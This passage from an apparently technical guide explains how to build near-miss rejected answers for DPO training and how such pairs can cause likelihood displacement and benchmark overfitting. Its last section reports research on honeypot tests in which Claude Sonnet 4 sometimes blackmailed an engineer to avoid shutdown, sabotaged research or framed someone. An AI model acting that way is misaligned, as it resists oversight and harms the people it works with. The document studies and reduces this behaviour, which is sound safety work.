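- They altered the correct grid directly, for example by shifting its contents, thinning its shapes or adding noise.
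- They took a program that solves the puzzle and reversed one part of its rule.
- They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the program's rule into something close to its opposite.

The last two produce grids that follow a coherent but wrong rule, much like a reply that applies the wrong deadline consistently.

Over three models and six benchmarks, DPO on such pairs raised accuracy an average of 2.48 points above SFT alone, counting only the best variant for each model and benchmark. The four families of direct alteration averaged gains of 1.66 to 2.04 points. The largest gain, 8.7 points, was on a benchmark so small that it amounts to about four puzzles. Breaking the rule didn't clearly work better than altering the grid. On the original benchmark, the best direct alteration did better for one model, reversing part of the rule did better for another, and the two tied for the third.

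A weaker model is another source of wrong answers. Asked about the headphones, a small model might say that they can't be returned for hygiene reasons. The conclusion is right, but the shop's document contains no such rule. A weaker model makes plenty of these mistakes even when the target model is usually right, and its answers have none of the traces that editing leaves. But the target model may no longer make these mistakes, and differences in writing style between the two models can reveal which answer was rejected.

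When an answer has several steps, both versions can share everything up to the first mistake:

- Shared: "The customer opened the headphones 20 days ago."
- Chosen next step: "The document allows returns of opened goods within 14 days."
- Rejected next step: "The document allows returns within 30 days."

In *Step-DPO* (2024), Lai and colleagues paired long mathematical solutions that share every step before the first mistake. The shared steps effectively become part of the prompt, so training compares only what comes after them. Finding the first mistake is difficult because a scorer that checks only final answers can't locate it, so a person or a judging model has to read the steps. If they mark the mistake too late, the shared steps contain the error and the chosen answer builds on it.

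### A recipe with quotas for each type of error

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, combine several of these methods. Their task gives a model two texts about the same event, such as two news reports, and asks for lists of sentences. One list contains pairs of sentences that agree, another contains pairs that conflict, and two more contain what appears in only one of the texts. The chosen answer is the reference list. They build the rejected answer as follows:

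1. Run a weaker model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, on the same texts and compare its list with the reference.
2. Classify the result as an omission (items are missing), a false positive (there are wrong items too many) or a replacement (wrong items take the place of right ones).
3. Discard lists that are correct, empty or very different in size from the reference.
4. For omissions and false positives, allow a difference of at most max(1, round(0.25 × the number of items in the reference)).
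5. Select lists to fit a quota for each type of error.
6. If the weaker model supplied nothing suitable, alter the reference list by removing, adding or replacing a few items. Any wrong items must come from the same two texts.
7. If the planned type of error is impossible, make a replacement instead. If that is impossible too, drop the example.

| List | Replacement | Omission | False positive |
|---|---|---|---|
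| Agreeing pairs | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Conflicting pairs | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Found in one text only (both lists) | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Step 6 makes the wrong items plausible. Suppose one report says that a policy will lower household costs and the other says it may raise them. That pair belongs in the list of conflicts. If both reports also say that a bill passed with votes from both parties, those sentences agree, but a rejected list can wrongly include them as a conflict. This wrong item concerns the right event and uses real sentences from both texts, so a model can't rule it out as off topic.

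The size limit works less well for short lists. It lets a rejected list differ by two items from a reference of eight, and by one item from a reference of two, which is half the list. A typical pair of texts in the collection has about eight agreements but only two conflicts, so the rejected lists of conflicts are often not very close to the reference.

The measured results are disappointing. These are for an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen-3-8B, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls both when a list misses right items and when it includes wrong ones:

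| List | Best prompt, no training | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing pairs | 40.7 | 46.3 | 60.0 |
| Conflicting pairs | 22.7 | 18.6 | 50.8 |
| Only in the first text | 63.7 | 65.8 | 79.3 |
| Only in the second text | 64.5 | 67.2 | 81.5 |

DPO did worse than SFT on every list for all four trained models, and three of the four scored lower on conflicts after DPO than with no training. For Qwen-3-8B, that drop comes from comparing DPO with the untrained model's score on the best of three prompts. With the plainest prompt, the untrained model scored 18.5 on conflicts, almost the same as after DPO.

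Hossain and Karmaker trained on no other kind of rejected answer, so these results don't show that near misses are worse than the alternatives. They suggest that pairs which differ in only a few items may give too weak a signal. Another possibility is that the pairs target the wrong weakness. Qwen-3-8B scored 75 without training when it only had to judge whether two given sentences conflict, but it did badly when it had to find the conflicts in the full texts. A rejected list with an agreement among the conflicts mostly teaches the model to tell agreement from conflict, which it already does fairly well. A stronger model found the right pair of sentences but gave it the wrong label in only 5.7% of 300 sampled errors.

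The third test would have exposed this problem early. The rejected answers came from a 1-billion-parameter model or from editing, and the quotas exist largely to keep length from revealing the answer. Neither the sources nor the quotas reflect how often Qwen-3-8B makes each type of mistake. A developer who has already recorded the target model's failures could base the quotas on them.

### A recipe that searches for nearly right solutions

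Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, search an existing collection of about 600,000 mathematical solutions for near misses instead of writing or altering answers. A program compares each solution with a reference solution and scores it for six kinds of fault. In one of their examples, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with $20. The correct change is $9.20. The rejected solution correctly works out that the notebooks cost $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 and answers $8.

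| Fault | Weight | Score for the notebook solution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Contradictory or unsupported steps | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Wrong formula or arithmetic | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Content unlike the reference solution | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Missing or surplus steps | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Steps out of order | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives an overall "wrongness" of 0.37. A second score, "absurdity", uses only contradictions, missing or surplus steps, order and content, so it measures how unreasonable the solution is apart from its final answer. The selection then works like this:

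1. Remove empty, cut-off and nonsensical solutions. About 520,000 remain.
2. Remove solutions with a correct final answer and all six scores below 0.05. About 380,000 remain.
3. Remove solutions that are completely off track, with wrongness above 0.9 and absurdity above 0.8. About 280,000 remain.
4. Form pairs in which the rejected solution has a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear fault in its logic or structure. This gives about 10,000 pairs.

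They also look for rejected solutions in which the model is confident. Each pair then gets a weight that determines how strongly it affects training. Before some smoothing, the weight is

wrongness + (1 − the model's confidence in the final answer) + perplexity/100

where perplexity measures how surprising the model finds the solution's wording. After smoothing, no pair can count for less than half or more than twice the standard amount.

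The selection favours confident mistakes, but the weighting partly counteracts this by giving more weight to unconfident ones. Perplexity typically ranges from 5 to 150, so it adds between 0.05 and 1.5 to the weight and can matter more than the other two terms. The model would be unlikely to write high-perplexity solutions itself, which is the opposite of what the third test requires.

The recipe did work, however. Lu and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models on these pairs and, for comparison, on random pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, for the same number of steps. Models trained on the selected pairs scored 2.4 to 3.0 points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Random pairs lowered MATH scores by about a point compared with no DPO. Lu and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels.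 A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and one arithmetic slip can spoil an otherwise sound solution, so pairs based only on the final answer will sometimes reward the worse reasoning.

This is fairly good evidence for careful selection, but the random pairs all had equal weights, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of selecting pairs from that of weighting them. The solutions also came from a 7-billion-parameter model and may contain mistakes that the smaller models wouldn't make. As a next step, Lu and colleagues suggest generating the solutions with the small model itself.

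The wrongness score can also flag correct solutions and miss incorrect ones. A correct solution that takes an unusual route might score 0.8 each for content, missing or surplus steps, and order. Its wrongness would be 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is high enough to make it a candidate for rejection. A solution whose only fault is the final answer scores 0.25 and is left out.

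### Near misses compared with other wrong answers

None of these experiments isolates how much the closeness of the wrong answer matters. Hamdan and Yuret came nearer to doing so by keeping right and wrong answers apart. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on school science questions with correct answers, and another copy on the same questions with wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they calculated for each option

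score = log-probability under the first copy − log-probability under the second copy

and picked the option with the highest score. An option does well if the copy trained on correct answers finds it likely and the copy trained on wrong answers does not. With this design, they could change the number or kind of wrong answers and leave everything else as it was.

The first copy alone reached 66%, and the two together reached 81%. Most of the improvement came suddenly. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers, which took only eight training updates, added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The paper bases its claim that a wrong answer can improve accuracy ten times as much as a correct one on this difference. The claim applies between about 64 and 256 examples, so it doesn't mean that 6,000 wrong answers improve accuracy as much as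 60,000 correct ones.

The effect didn't depend much on the correct answers. When they replaced the first copy with the original model, which had no fine-tuning, the learning curve looked similar. They conclude that a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, and that training on them must have brought out knowledge it already had.

They then tried three kinds of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the correct answer is table salt, these were:

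- A near miss from the same question: "salt water".
- An irrelevant answer from another science question: "reduce the energy requirements".
- An unrelated answer from a different benchmark: "is playing the piano".

More plausible wrong answers gave better results. Near misses raised accuracy 15 points above that of the copy trained only on correct answers, while unrelated answers raised it 4 points, to about 70%. Roughly a quarter of the benefit therefore did not come from learning which tempting answers are wrong.

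Some of the remaining benefit might come from the second copy learning how the question writers tend to phrase wrong options, since the wrong options in the training and test questions came from the same collection. The experiment also differs from DPO because it trains two separate models that can choose between given answers but can't easily write new ones. It supports preferring near misses to unrelated text, but it provides little evidence about how large the benefit would be for an assistant that writes its own replies.

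### Checking the finished pairs

Some rejected answers may actually be correct. A mislabelled near miss is worse than a mislabelled "yes lol", because the assistant learns to avoid an answer it might well have given. A person who listed all the conflicts in 100 of Hossain and Karmaker's text pairs found 182, of which 14 were missing from the automatically built reference lists. If the weaker model had found one of those 14, the recipe would have counted it as a false positive and could have used the model's list as a rejected answer.

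The developer should read a random sample of the pairs without knowing which answer is marked as chosen. If all 100 rejected answers in a sample are wrong, probably fewer than 3% of all the rejected answers are correct, since a higher share would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time.

To check whether anything other than correctness predicts the label, a developer can hide the prompts and try to pick out the chosen answer by its length, format or first word. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the assistant can learn the same shortcut.

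With Hossain and Karmaker's quotas, a list's length can hint at whether it is correct. An omission makes the rejected list shorter, a false positive makes it longer, and a replacement leaves it about the same. For agreeing pairs, omissions and false positives balance, so length gives no hint. For conflicts, the quotas are 15% omissions, 40% false positives and 45% replacements. Always choosing the shorter list would be right for all the false positives and half the replacements, or 62.5% of the time. Learning to prefer shorter lists may help a model that lists too many conflicts, but it wouldn't teach the model what a conflict is.

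CLAIR may have a similar problem with length. DPO on its pairs lengthened the model's answers by an average of 966 characters, compared with 341 for DPO on pairs of the model's own answers ranked by a judge.

In the shop, the word "no" is probably the most dangerous cue, so about half of the pairs should have a chosen answer that accepts the return and a near miss that refuses it, for example by applying the 14-day rule to a sealed box.

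A few types of error may dominate a set of rejected answers. Yang and colleagues saw a possible case of this with puzzle rules that GPT-5.4 had rewritten. Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.1% with rewritten rules for 100 puzzles, 59.1% with 200, and 59.6% with 400. The score at 200 was slightly below its score before DPO, and the other two models also dipped at 200. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 kept making the same few kinds of change, such as extracting part of the grid or drawing an outline, and they think these dominated the smaller set. The dips amount to only two to four puzzles out of 400, so they could be chance.

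The developer can check whether the pairs reflect the assistant's actual mistakes by labelling each pair with the mistake in its rejected answer, then comparing the counts with the failure record. If the assistant confuses the two deadlines in 40% of its failures but 90% of the pairs are about deadlines, the set needs fewer deadline pairs and more pairs about other mistakes. Automatic editing makes this imbalance likely, since swapping a number is much easier than inventing a plausible misreading of the policy on gifts.

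## What near-miss pairs do in preference training

With a set of checked pairs, the shop's developer can start DPO. Near misses are difficult to use with DPO because it rewards a wider gap in likelihood between the two answers, and that gap can widen even as the correct answer becomes less likely.

### The loss and its gradient

The method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For one pair, training minimises

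loss = −log σ(m)

m = β × {[log π(c) − log π_ref(c)] − [log π(r) − log π_ref(r)]}

- c is the chosen answer and r is the rejected answer to the same prompt.
- π(c) is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen answer, and π_ref(c) is the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it. The reference is usually a copy of the model from before DPO.
- β is a positive number. A smaller β lets the model drift further from the reference.
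- σ(m) is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- m is the margin, which measures how far the gap between the two answers has widened since training began.

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693, for every pair. This includes pairs where the model already preferred the chosen answer, because the loss depends only on changes from the reference.

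Each update moves the model's weights in the direction

β × σ(−m) × [the direction that raises log π(c) − the direction that raises log π(r)]

The factor σ(−m) weights the pair. It starts at 0.5, then falls to 0.27 when m reaches 1 and to 0.05 when m reaches 3. If the gap has moved the wrong way and m is −1, the weight is 0.73. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

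The weight falls slowly, however. With β at 0.1, m reaches 3 only when the gap in log-probability has widened by 30, which changes the ratio between the two probabilities by a factor of about ten trillion. DPO therefore keeps training the model to widen the gap long after it has, for practical purposes, stopped confusing the two answers.

### Which words the training acts on

A model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each token's probability depends on everything before it. Consider the edited pair from the shop:

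- Chosen: "Thanks for getting in touch! You opened the headphones 20 days ago, which is past our 14-day limit for opened goods, so you can't return them."
- Rejected: "Thanks for getting in touch! You opened the headphones 20 days ago, which is within our 30-day limit, so you can return them."

The two answers have the same wording and context up to "which is", so the terms for that part are equal and cancel in the loss and its gradient. Training starts to have an effect at "past" and "within", where the assistant has to apply the right rule.

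The next word is "our" in both answers, but it doesn't cancel, because the model gives it different probabilities after "which is past" in the chosen answer and "which is within" in the rejected one. The same goes for "return them" at the end. DPO raises the probability of these words in the chosen answer and lowers it in the rejected one, although nothing is wrong with them in either.

The two replies in a near-miss pair can be similar overall but still differ from the first word. If the correct reply begins "I'm afraid not" and the near miss begins "Good news!", some of the training goes into making one opening more likely than the other. Putting the reason before the verdict in both replies avoids this.

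*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) leaves the unchanged words out of the comparison. If the wrong answer is ABCD and the corrected one is AXCZ, it applies the DPO loss only to B and D in the wrong answer and X and Z in the corrected one. Ordinary DPO would also include C. *GAW-PO* (2026) is less strict and gives each token of the rejected answer its own weight, since most of them may have nothing to do with why the answer is wrong.

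### How the correct answer can become less likely

Suppose β is 0.1 and the correct reply to the headphones question starts with a log-probability of −20, against −22 for the near miss. Here are two possible results of training:

| | Correct reply | Near miss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −22 | 0.693 |
| Correct reply rises | −16 | −28 | 0.313 |
| Correct reply falls | −24 | −36 | 0.313 |

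In the last row, the log-probability of the correct reply fell by 4 and that of the near miss fell by 14. The margin is 0.1 × (−4 + 14) = 1, so the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313. This is the same loss as in the row above, even though the correct reply is now about 55 times less likely than before training.

Several groups reported this problem in 2024. In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues suggested that pairs with little difference in wording were a cause. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the problem likelihood displacement and studied where the lost probability goes. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one. In the shop, this might be another polite refusal that cites the 14-day rule. Displacement is catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers.

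The catastrophic kind can occur even when each answer is a single word. A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and it has another list for each possible next word. It scores each word by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. DPO moves the text's list toward the chosen word's list and away from the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, these two movements mostly cancel, and the remaining change may have little to do with why the chosen word was right.

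For a toy example, suppose that each list has only two entries, one for disagreement and one for mildness, and that the model should learn to prefer "No" to "Never":

| Word | Numbers | Starting probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (3, 1) | 60% | +2 | −0.2 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, −1) | 10% | −2 | −4.2 |
| Yes | (−3, 2) | 30% | +4 | +1.8 |

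The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), so disagreement has dropped out and only mildness is left. "Yes" is the mildest of the three and gains the most. The last column subtracts the average change in score, weighted by probability, which is 2.2. (The changes are rates for a very small update, and the example ignores the fact that training also changes the words' own numbers.)

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. They trained OLMo-1B on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

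They then tested whether Pal and colleagues had been right about wording. For each model, they ranked the pairs in two general chat datasets by similarity, trained on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and measured what happened to the chosen answers. Similar wording did not predict displacement. A measure based on the model's internal representations did:

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

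H_c is the sum of the model's internal vectors across the chosen answer, H_r is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the dots are inner products. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell.

This result is only partly reassuring for near misses. General chat datasets probably contain few pairs that differ by a single edit, so the test provides little evidence about such pairs. The score also depends on length. It is close to 0 for two almost identical answers, but a long rejected answer can score much higher because its sum has more terms. A version that corrects for length, which Razin and colleagues used in their next experiment, is better suited to near misses.

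The training in that experiment was meant only to make two models better at refusing harmful requests. Each model generated two answers to each request, and refusals were preferred to compliant answers. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

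These pairs were close, but most were not near misses, because the rejected answer was also a refusal, which isn't wrong. Checking that every rejected answer is wrong would have excluded them. The chosen answers need checking too, because training only on pairs in which both answers complied with the request also lowered refusal rates.

Later work broadly accepts that displacement happens but is less settled on the cause. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists 11 papers that report it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute it to pairs of similar answers but measure similarity differently. It also points out that displacement matters more in mathematics than in ordinary conversation, because few answers to a mathematics problem are correct and lost probability is therefore likely to go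 to wrong ones. The shop's questions are closer to mathematics in this respect.

Another explanation, from Ren and Sutherland, is that lowering the probability of a rejected answer shifts probability to whatever the model already finds most likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether this holds over a whole training run. They measured whether earlier updates had moved the model toward the answers it gave after training. On prompts like those in training, most of the movement toward these final answers came from the chosen answers, and the rejected ones had no clear effect. On prompts from another dataset, the rejected answers at first moved the model away from its final answers and later moved it toward them. The effect of a single update on the probabilities is therefore a poor guide to the model's final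 answers.

### The dispute over difficult pairs

If close pairs can do damage, it may be better to leave them out. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue for removing the pairs that are hardest for a model. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and calculated each pair's loss under the model that was not trained on it. They averaged these losses over three random splits.

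Across four models and two datasets, training on the hardest pairs made the models worse. Several simple explanations failed:

- Wrong labels: swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the decline.
- Order: training on the easier pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them.
- Learning rate: neither raising nor lowering it helped.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs were beyond the models' abilities. The results support this, since the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

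Training on only the easier half of the pairs raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.5% to 25.3%. In this benchmark, a judging model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The gain was smaller, from 18.2% to 24.9%, after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. When another group repeated the comparison with a different judge, the corrected score was slightly lower than for ordinary DPO (8.9% against 9.4%). Longer answers may account for much of the benefit.

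That group was Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, who argue that difficult pairs are useful but that DPO is the wrong way to train on them. Their method, MixDPO, uses the quality ratings that come with the dataset:

1. Subtract the rejected answer's rating from the chosen answer's.
2. Sort the pairs from the largest difference to the smallest.
3. Train with DPO on the pairs with a difference of at least 0.5.
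4. For the rest, ignore the rejected answer and use SFT on the chosen one.

About 7,400 of the roughly 61,000 pairs were used for SFT. SFT directly raises the chosen answer's probability, so training on those pairs can't cause displacement the way DPO does.

| Llama-3-8B | DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 16.8% | 36.7% |
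| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 20.4% | 16.6% |
| MT-Bench (two-turn conversations), out of 10 | 5.94 | 6.17 |

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are large, but the loss on Arena-Hard doesn't fit the paper's claim of consistent improvement. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 sent about 18,700 pairs to SFT, and the length-corrected score dropped to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO.

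Some evidence also suggests that models learn most from close pairs. Hamdan and Yuret got much more benefit from plausible wrong answers than from unrelated ones, and Lu and colleagues got better mathematics results from selected near misses than from random pairs. Pang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which removing difficult pairs hurt DPO on truthfulness tasks.

Deshmukh and colleagues test the effect of closeness most directly. They took problems that a model had failed in all 16 attempts and had a stronger model correct its answers with as few changes as possible. They then varied the size of the correction while keeping the corrected answers right. Larger corrections made the model lose more of its other abilities for the same gain on the hard problems. Their measure of retained ability was 0.916 with minimal corrections and 0.744 with solutions written without reference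 to the model's attempt. However, their training differed from ordinary DPO because the loss covered only the edited words and they added SFT on the model's own correct answers.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "difficult" has several meanings. Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult when a rater saw almost no difference in quality between the two replies. A reply with the wrong deadline differs by only a few words from the correct one, but a competent rater would score it far lower, so MixDPO would treat the pair as easy. Gao and colleagues call a pair difficult when training on other pairs doesn't teach the model to rank it correctly. Some near misses will be difficult in this sense, especially if the assistant doesn't understand the rule involved. The shop's developer should therefore be wary of pairs in which the better answer is a matter of taste, but can keep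 those that a rule or fact settles.

### Easy pairs first

A compromise is to keep the difficult pairs but save them for last. Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) did this with Curri-DPO, in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. They took 5,000 prompts with four answers each, ranked the answers by GPT-4's ratings, and trained in three rounds. The chosen answer was always the best one. The rejected answer was the worst in round one, the third best in round two and the second best in round three. The model trained in each round became the reference model for the next.

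| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28 |
| Best against worst only | 7.08 |
| All three pairs, no order | 6.91 |
| Easy to hard, original reference | 6.94 |
| Easy to hard, updated reference | 7.43 |

The full method did best, but the ordering alone added only 0.03 points, while updating the reference added 0.49. An update resets every margin to 0 and every weight to 0.5, so the model can move further from where it started. Updating doesn't always help. When Pattnaik and colleagues ranked the answers by the model's own log-probabilities, the model scored 7.36 with the original reference and 7.01 with the updated one. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

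*2D-Curri-DPO* (Li and Zhang, 2025) also orders the pairs by prompt difficulty, which it estimates from how much the quality of ten sampled answers varies. It replaces the reference model only when the model being trained has moved far enough away from it.

### Comparing the remedies

Two common remedies change the loss. A developer can add an SFT term, which subtracts a multiple of the chosen answer's log-probability, so that the loss rises when that answer becomes less likely. The other option is DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, which subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen answer falls below its starting probability:

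penalty = β × λ × max(0, log π_ref(c) − log π(c))

where λ sets the penalty's strength. Applied to the earlier example, with a weight of 0.1 on the SFT term and λ at 5, they give these losses:

| | DPO | DPO with SFT term | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.693 | 2.693 | 0.693 |
| Correct reply rises | 0.313 | 1.913 | 0.313 |
| Correct reply falls | 0.313 | 2.713 | 1.313 |

With suitable settings, either remedy gives the bad result a higher loss than no training at all. The SFT term needs a weight above about 0.095, because the bad result lowers the DPO loss by 0.38 but also lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 4. The SFT term keeps pushing the chosen answer's probability up throughout training, whereas the DPO-Positive penalty disappears once that probability is back at its starting value.

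Filtering removes risky pairs without changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them, and raised them more than training on the full dataset with an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. A small team may not have enough pairs to discard 85% of them.

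The remedies did badly when Pang and colleagues tried them on general chat data with Llama-3-8B:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% |
| CHES filter, 90% of pairs kept | 8.1% |
| CHES filter, 50% of pairs kept | 6.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.5% |
| DPO with SFT term | 4.3% |

Only their own MixDPO did better than ordinary DPO. They had an interest in that result and may not have tuned the other methods as carefully. A more general explanation is that a chat prompt has many good answers, so most displacement may be benign, as Razin and colleagues themselves suggest. If so, preventing it brings little benefit and hinders the model. A remedy is more likely to do more good than harm where few answers are acceptable, as with refusals or return deadlines.

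Pairs can also stop being useful as the model changes. Halfway through training, the model may no longer write the near misses it produced beforehand, and making them even less likely teaches it nothing. Deshmukh and colleagues address this by sampling new answers in each round and correcting whatever the model gets wrong at that point. When they reused the original corrections instead, the results collapsed as the model moved away from them. Fresh pairs don't protect against displacement, though. Razin and colleagues sampled both answers in each pair from the model they were about to train, and refusal rates still fell sharply for both models.

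A model can get worse at other tasks even when the chosen answers stay about as likely as before. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an SFT term largely stopped the chosen answers from becoming less likely, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training data.

For the shop, a sensible first run would use pairs whose rejected answers are all verifiably wrong, a small SFT term, and new pairs after each round. No experiment has tested that exact combination on near misses, so the developer should compare it with ordinary DPO in a small test.

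### What to watch during a run

A developer who plots only the loss, the margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin would see nothing wrong in the bad result above, because the loss fell, the margin rose to 1, and the pair counts as correctly ranked. It is better to plot the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately, using pairs outside the training set.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Probable meaning |
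|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The training is working as intended |
| Steady | Falls | The model is avoiding the mistake, but may not be giving the correct answer more often |
| Falls | Falls faster | Displacement, which may be benign or catastrophic |
| Rises | Rises more slowly | The model is learning what the answers have in common, such as their style, and may still make the mistake |
| Steady | Steady | The learning rate is too low, or the pairs are too difficult |

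If the gap widens on the training pairs but not on the others, the model is probably memorising.

For near-miss pairs, the developer should also plot the log-probabilities from the first differing word onward. The shared opening has no direct effect on the loss, but its probability can still change because the same weights produce every word. If the assistant stops beginning its replies with "Thanks for getting in touch!", the log-probability curves for both full replies will fall, even if it has become much better at applying the deadline.

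The curves don't show where lost probability has gone, but the developer can find out by sampling eight answers to each of a few dozen prompts from each saved version of the model and scoring them. If the chosen answers are becoming less likely but the pass rate is rising, the probability has probably just moved to other correct answers. If the pass rate is falling too, the developer should stop the run and read the new answers.

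If a run updates the reference model, all of these plots should still use the original model as their baseline. Otherwise each update resets the measured change to zero, and a chosen answer that loses 4 units of log-probability in each of three rounds will never appear to have lost more than 4, although it has lost 12 in total.

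## How a curriculum overfits to its benchmark

Suppose a round of training raises the assistant's score on the shop's 900 prompts from 50% to 80%. The rise isn't just regression to the mean, but customers may still not be getting better answers. There are at least four ways for a score to improve more than the behaviour it is supposed to measure:

| Route | What it might look like in the shop |
|---|---|
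| Copied or reworded questions | The training set includes rewordings of the 900 prompts, and the assistant memorises the answers |
| A shared template | Every prompt gives the purchase date before the question, and the assistant only learns to handle questions laid out that way |
| Habits of the scorer | The judging model likes replies that quote the policy, so the assistant quotes it even when it isn't relevant |
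| Repeated choice | The developer tries 20 curricula and keeps the one with the luckiest score |

### Copied and reworded questions

A failure-based curriculum starts from benchmark questions, so copies of those questions can easily end up in the training data. Suppose the developer trains the assistant on the 100 prompts it never solved in testing, along with their correct answers, and it memorises them all. The true pass rate on those prompts rises from about 10% to 100%. Because they make up a ninth of the benchmark, the overall score rises by about 10 points, even if the assistant has learned nothing about any other question.

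The usual safeguard is to search the training set for runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. This catches exact copies but not paraphrases. If a model rewrites "headphones opened 20 days ago" as "earbuds I unsealed nearly three weeks back", the search finds nothing. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes skipping the search for one collection of web text because models had rephrased almost a third of it.

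The effect of training on test questions depends on the training method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the training questions from MATH and another on the test questions, then gave both the test. With SFT, the copy trained on the test questions scored 64.2% and the other 42.0%, both below the 68.8% the model scored before fine-tuning. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, both scored 74.0%. The gap after reinforcement learning was also close to zero on three other benchmarks.

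One possible reason is that GRPO doesn't supply any answers to memorise. The paper instead favours the explanation that the training and test questions are so alike that practising on one set helps about as much as practising on the other. If that's right, training on half of the 900 prompts and testing on the other half gives the shop's developer only limited protection, because the split would expose memorised answers but not a skill that works only on prompts written in the same way.

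### Training on scenarios like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of this second problem. It describes Anthropic's attempts to fix a failure in Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested the model with three honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model is an agent with access to a company's email, which reveals that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model could use the affair to blackmail him. Another honeypot gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and the third a chance to frame someone for a crime. On average, the model took the harmful action 22% of the time.

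Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. One piece of evidence is that it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The first attempt was to train on scenarios structured like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots, and a judging model helped select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the bait. SFT on these reduced the rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%, a surprisingly small improvement given that every example showed the right decision in a similar situation.

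The researchers next changed the answers. They had Claude generate new ones with extra instructions in its prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, then removed these instructions before training. The new answers reached the same decisions as the old ones but were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. The old ones often just ignored the chance to misbehave. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%.

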